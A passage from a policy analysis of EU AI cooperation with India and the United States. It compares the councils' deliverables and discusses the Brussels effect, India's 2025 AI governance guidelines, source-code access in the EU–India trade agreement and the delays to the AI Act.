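| Metrics repository | None apparent | Joint tools and frameworks for responsible AI, 2025 | Promised, in a different form |
| Risk tracker | None apparent | None | Absent |
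| Joint tests | None apparent from the council | Collaboration on testing and evaluation, January 2026 | Promised |
| Link between institutions | Dialogue held in July 2024 | AI Office and IndiaAI Mission, 2025; Safety Institute added in 2026 | Begun |

No item is matched. Calling the link between institutions "begun" is generous, because the evidence for it is the exchanges of best practice and the summit panels, not a known meeting between the institutions.

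The EU and the US did not visibly deliver a repository, a tracker or joint tests either, so the gap between the two councils is narrower than the number of absent items suggests. The largest differences are the roadmap that the EU and the US adopted and their two editions of the terminology. Both depended on small groups of experts who worked on AI between ministerial meetings. The EU–India council has no known group of this kind.

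India was also not an initial member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which gave the US a second route to joint testing.

### What India has and the US did not

The EU and India have gone further in joint supercomputing. Training a large AI model takes a great many calculations, which supercomputers can provide, and researchers can use the same machines for simulations, such as those of floods or the climate. The GANANA project, launched in 2025, develops uses for such machines. Its budget is nearly €5 million from Horizon Europe, according to the European Commission's *Key outcomes of the second EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2025), and both sides have confirmed financial support.

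GANANA is the clearest example of funding for the council's AI-related work, but its connection to AI is partly indirect. Its main purpose is supercomputing, though the Commission expects it to "help towards common efforts in building capacities for AI applications". Its funding is also small compared with the €60 million for batteries, marine litter and hydrogen.

In January 2026 the leaders proposed widening this work to include access to each other's facilities, joint doctoral programmes and machine learning applications. They also wanted common benchmarking standards. These would presumably measure how well the computers perform rather than whether an AI system is trustworthy, so they would not replace the measurement work in the 2022 AI Roadmap.

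India's planned membership of Horizon Europe would also go well beyond the AI research arrangement between the EU and the US. Jacob explains that Indian organisations will be able to receive EU research money directly and lead joint projects once the remaining procedures are complete. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the research commissioner, hoped in July that membership could begin at the start of 2027. The EU could then fund joint AI research even if the two sides never write a roadmap.

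## Whether the EU is spreading its AI rules through the councils

The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules to countries outside the EU. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that the EU can achieve this without having to "seek other nations' cooperation". The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules to what they sell elsewhere because keeping one version is cheaper or simpler, and de jure when other governments copy the rules into their own law. The Cato Institute's *Brussels Effect*, a review of Bradford's later book, gives the example of American technology firms that followed the GDPR worldwide.

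Bradford sets five conditions for the de facto form:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The government has the institutions to write and enforce rules.
- It wants stricter rules than other governments do.
- The rules cover something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to consumers.
- Companies find it impractical or too expensive to make separate versions for different markets.

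The last condition is the least certain for AI. A developer trains a large model once, at great expense, so a duty to test it before release can affect users everywhere. But companies can also withhold a product from one region, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some Llama models out of the EU. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) studied the AI Act while it was still a proposal and tentatively predicted both forms of the effect for parts of it.

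The de facto Brussels effect needs no council, because companies respond to the law and the market. A council could help with the de jure form. Its members can agree on terms, take common positions in standards bodies, put regulators in touch and make trade benefits depend on a partner's rules. Critics object to the last of these, which is the most forceful. In *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), the Washington think tank ITIF sides with those who accuse the EU of imposing its rules through conditions on market access, without regard for local circumstances.

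### What the EU wants from its partners on AI

In December 2020, the EU proposed working with the Biden administration on a "Transatlantic AI Agreement" that would serve as a blueprint for regional and global standards. The EU–US council produced a roadmap on measurement instead.

The EU asked India for less. The *Joint Communication on a New Strategic EU-India Agenda*, issued by the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief in September 2025, proposes cooperation on language models, training data, public services and safety testing. Its passage on AI does not mention the AI Act or ask India to pass an AI law. The Commission was more direct about data protection, where it wanted to "promote convergence" in how the two sides apply their rules. It also proposed closer work between regulators on data governance, online platforms, digital markets and cybersecurity, but did not include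 AI.

EU and Indian leaders adopted much of the AI passage four months later in their summit agenda, some of it word for word. The Commission therefore had considerable influence over what the two sides wrote about AI, but its wording does not commit India to any rule.

### The United States, from voluntary measures to opposition

While the EU–US council was meeting, the Biden administration relied mostly on voluntary measures. Leading AI companies made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and NIST's risk framework was optional. An executive order in October 2023 did require developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

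Congress passed no general AI law in those years. Colorado passed one in 2024 but later delayed it. The law put duties on developers and users of "high-risk" systems, a category also found in the AI Act. It was the American law that most resembled the EU's, but it did not come from the council, because American states were not members.

Since 2025 the US government has openly opposed EU digital rules. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Later that month President Donald Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that single out American technology companies. The EU–US council had not persuaded Washington to accept the EU's approach, much less adopt it.

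Several American companies have nevertheless moved closer to EU rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2025, while Meta refused. The four signed more than a year after the EU–US council's last meeting, to make it easier to comply with a law that applies to them in the EU anyway. This fits Bradford's account of market pressure, although signing does not show that a company follows the code outside the EU.

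### India's AI governance guidelines

India published its AI guidelines in November 2025, nine months after its ministers endorsed trustworthy AI at the EU–India council. The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by an expert committee, conclude that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage. According to the guidelines, existing laws already cover many harms. For example, the criminal code applies to deepfakes that impersonate people, and the data protection act applies to the use of personal data for training without consent.

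The committee recommended specific amendments where the law has gaps. One candidate is the law against prenatal sex selection, because an AI model that reads medical scans could be misused to reveal the sex of a foetus. Sector regulators, such as the central bank for finance, would enforce the rules. The committee advised them to avoid "compliance-heavy requirements", such as mandatory approvals, unless necessary. The AI Act's assessment of high-risk systems before sale is one such requirement.

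The committee accepted that precautions should increase with risk. A low-risk application might need only transparency reports and a complaints procedure, while one in health or finance might need more. This is close to the EU's risk-based approach, but most of the precautions are voluntary. The committee also wanted India to classify risks by evidence of harm in India rather than adopt another country's categories. It expected that some voluntary measures might become mandatory and listed new laws among its long-term options, so India could still move closer to the EU.

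The guidelines' seven principles come from a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. One is "Innovation over Restraint", which the government's Press Information Bureau repeated among the main points of its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), less than three weeks after the January summit with the EU. An annex to the guidelines describes the approaches of 13 jurisdictions, including the EU, the US and China, without choosing any as a model, though foreign influence is easier to find in the guidelines' details.

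| Part of the guidelines | Foreign or international source |
|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Same wording as the OECD's |
| Definition of a deepfake | Same wording as the AI Act's |
| Description of an AI incident | The OECD's |
| Example of voluntary commitments | The G7's code of conduct for AI developers |
| List of 26 Indian technical standards | All adopted from ISO and the IEC |

The deepfake definition is the clearest case of copying from the AI Act, but it is in a glossary and creates no duty. The committee may not have taken it directly from the Act, since the EU–US terminology had also borrowed the Act's definition.

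The standards matter more in practice because engineers use them to build and test systems. India's list includes ISO texts on risk management and trustworthiness, so India has followed the international bodies on the two subjects where the European committee declined to work jointly with ISO.

### AI and source code in the trade agreement

Governments can use trade agreements to influence AI policy. Khorana and Mahate examined 16 agreements with rules relevant to AI, such as those on privacy, data flows and where companies must keep their computers. The EU–India agreement has few such rules. The European Commission's *EU-India Free Trade Agreement* (2026) lists twenty chapters, none of them on AI. The digital trade chapter, as published in *Digital Trade* (2026) by India's Department of Commerce, mentions AI only in a footnote to its rule on source code. Lawyers may still revise the text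 before the signing.

Source code is the instructions programmers write to make software work. Under Article 9.9, neither side may require a company from the other to hand over its code or give access to it as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. One of several exceptions lets regulators and the official bodies that check whether products meet legal requirements demand access for an inspection, examination or investigation. They must be enforcing a law with a legitimate public purpose and must protect the code from disclosure. The footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among these purposes.

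Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, argues that the exceptions are too narrow because Indian regulators can look at the code only once a case is under way. By then, bias or a safety fault in a lending or medical system may already have harmed many people. The EU, meanwhile, keeps its own powers to examine AI systems under the AI Act. Kushe also notes that India's agreement with the United Kingdom expressly mentions "algorithmic accountability", while the EU agreement does not.

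The text gives India more room than this. It allows regulators to demand access "as a condition for import, export, distribution, sale or use", which would include checks before a product reaches the market. It also covers the bodies that carry out such checks. But regulators may use the exception only to enforce a law or regulation, and India has decided for now against a separate AI law, so its own policy may limit its regulators more than the agreement does. Kushe's criticism is stronger on records, because Article 9.9 does not require companies to keep logs of how a system behaved.

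The source code rule also protects the AI Act. Without the rule's exception for AI, an Indian company might have argued that European inspectors could not examine its code. The exception allows the EU to enforce its own law in Europe, and India may use it too but does not have to.

The EU can put stronger pressure on India over climate policy than over AI. It charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel, and the European Commission has said it will deduct any carbon price already paid in India. India therefore has a financial reason to put its own price on carbon. The EU offers no comparable reward for adopting an AI law.

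### Data, rights and the room for convergence

In the digital trade chapter, the EU and India recognise privacy as a fundamental right, but each decides how much protection to give personal data. The chapter does not commit them to letting data flow freely between them, and they have up to five years after the agreement enters into force to reconsider adding such a commitment. *India-EU Free Trade Agreement*, from the New Delhi think tank CSEP, calls data flows the most controversial issue and finds the chapter notable for "what it carefully avoids". Data flows affect AI directly because companies need data to train and test their systems and often want to move it between countries.

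The European Commission is more hopeful and sees potential to connect European and Indian data systems securely. Its hope has some basis, since about 6,000 European companies operate in India. An Indian office that builds software for the European market must take the AI Act into account whatever Indian law requires, and may then use the same methods for other customers.

Some people in India also want rules closer to the EU's. Kushe, who thinks the EU has made it harder for India to have European-style oversight, would like regulators to assess high-risk systems before use and audit them regularly afterwards. Kushe sees the five-year review as a chance to obtain those powers.

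Changes on the European side may also narrow the differences. In November 2025, the Indian committee asked whether limits on collecting and reusing personal data are compatible with the way AI systems learn. That same month, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would make it easier for companies to justify training AI on personal data.

### Changes to the AI Act

The Commission also proposed in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's main duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. One reason was that the technical standards that companies needed were late. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in 2026. The duties will apply from December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

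Besides changing the timetable, the Commission's proposal would simplify duties for more mid-sized companies. It would also end companies' obligation to train their staff in AI and instead give governments the task of encouraging such training. The Act's basic design did not change. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its duties on general-purpose models since August 2025.

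The delay has two consequences for the Brussels effect. Companies do not yet have to follow the rules on high-risk systems, so it is too early to judge how far companies will apply those rules outside the EU. The change also gives other governments less reason to copy the Act now, since they would be adopting rules the EU has postponed and partly simplified. India's preference for waiting therefore looks less unusual than it did when the Act was passed.

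### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada

Two councils are a small sample, and India and the US are both unusually large and powerful. The EU also signed digital partnerships with Japan and South Korea in 2022 and with Singapore and Canada in 2023. These are non-binding agreements to cooperate on digital policy, including AI. If regular talks with the EU led governments to copy its rules, these four countries should show some sign of it.

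| Partner | Approach to AI |
|---|---|
| Japan | A 2025 law to promote AI, with non-binding guidelines |
| South Korea | A binding law with duties for "high-impact" systems and modest fines |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and testing tools |
| Canada | A proposed law that failed to pass |

The table draws mainly on the annex to the Indian guidelines, which lists Canada's bill as still before parliament, although the bill lapsed in January 2025.

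Only South Korea has adopted a law that resembles the AI Act. The EU's law may have influenced it, but the partnership is unlikely to be the main reason for the resemblance, because Japan signed the same kind of agreement in the same year and chose a much lighter approach. As with the two councils, the EU can hold regular talks on AI with countries that regulate it very differently, but the talks do not seem to bring the two sides' laws closer together.

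### Four readings of what the councils are for

Four explanations of the EU's purpose are common or plausible, and each leads to different expectations.

| Reading | What it predicts | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The EU exports its AI model | Partners adopt binding, risk-based rules, and the EU links them to trade | Poorly; the EU has spread some of its vocabulary |
| The EU mainly wants strategic partners | Money and firm plans go to supply chains and security, and AI rules come second | Well |
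| Influence runs both ways | Partners' ideas appear in joint texts and projects | Well for American definitions; partly for Indian digital systems |
| The councils keep officials talking | Ministers repeat promises that produce little | Well for most AI promises; poorly for other work |

In the trade agreement, the Commission had a strong inducement to offer India, but there is no public evidence that it asked for an AI law in return. It also completed the negotiations without settling data flows, on which it openly wanted convergence. This makes it less likely that the Commission wants partners to adopt rules like its own and simply lacks the means to persuade them, though that remains possible.

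The EU–India council's agenda, like the dates and motives behind the councils, supports the case for strategic partnership. The Commission's 2025 strategy assigns the council work on semiconductors, solar energy, medicines and food supplies, and proposes adding investment screening and the prevention of technology leaks. Senior officials reviewed relations in November 2026 and issued a joint statement that placed the council's work under supply chains and economic security, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *India, EU resolve to boost tech and investment ties* (2026). AI fits this reading too, since both sides treat it as a strategic technology as well as something to regulate. Virkkunen and colleagues presented the July 2026 meeting as a way to strengthen Europe's "tech sovereignty" through partnerships.

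The EU and the United States influenced each other through their shared terminology, which took many definitions from American sources. The best evidence of two-way influence between the EU and India is in digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which governments and companies build other services. India has more experience than the EU of running these systems for very large populations. In 2025 the two sides agreed to promote such systems together in other countries, and their trade agreement supports the EU–India council's work on making their digital identity systems compatible.

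The European Commission described its own role as setting standards and India's as contributing experience of large platforms. It named solar energy and disaster resilience as examples of existing joint work in other countries, but no digital system. The committee behind India's AI guidelines thought the country's approach could benefit others in the Global South and recommended digital public infrastructure as an affordable way for them to adopt AI. The EU could therefore end up helping to spread an Indian model, at least for the systems on which AI services run.

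The view that the councils mainly keep officials talking is consistent with the missing repository and risk tracker, and with the joint tools that the EU and India promised in 2025. It does not explain the two editions of the terminology or the negotiations on Horizon Europe, which needed sustained work. It also does not fit how the EU–US council ended. Regular talks would have been most useful after January 2025, when the two sides' disagreement over digital rules became much worse, but the ministers had stopped meeting by then.
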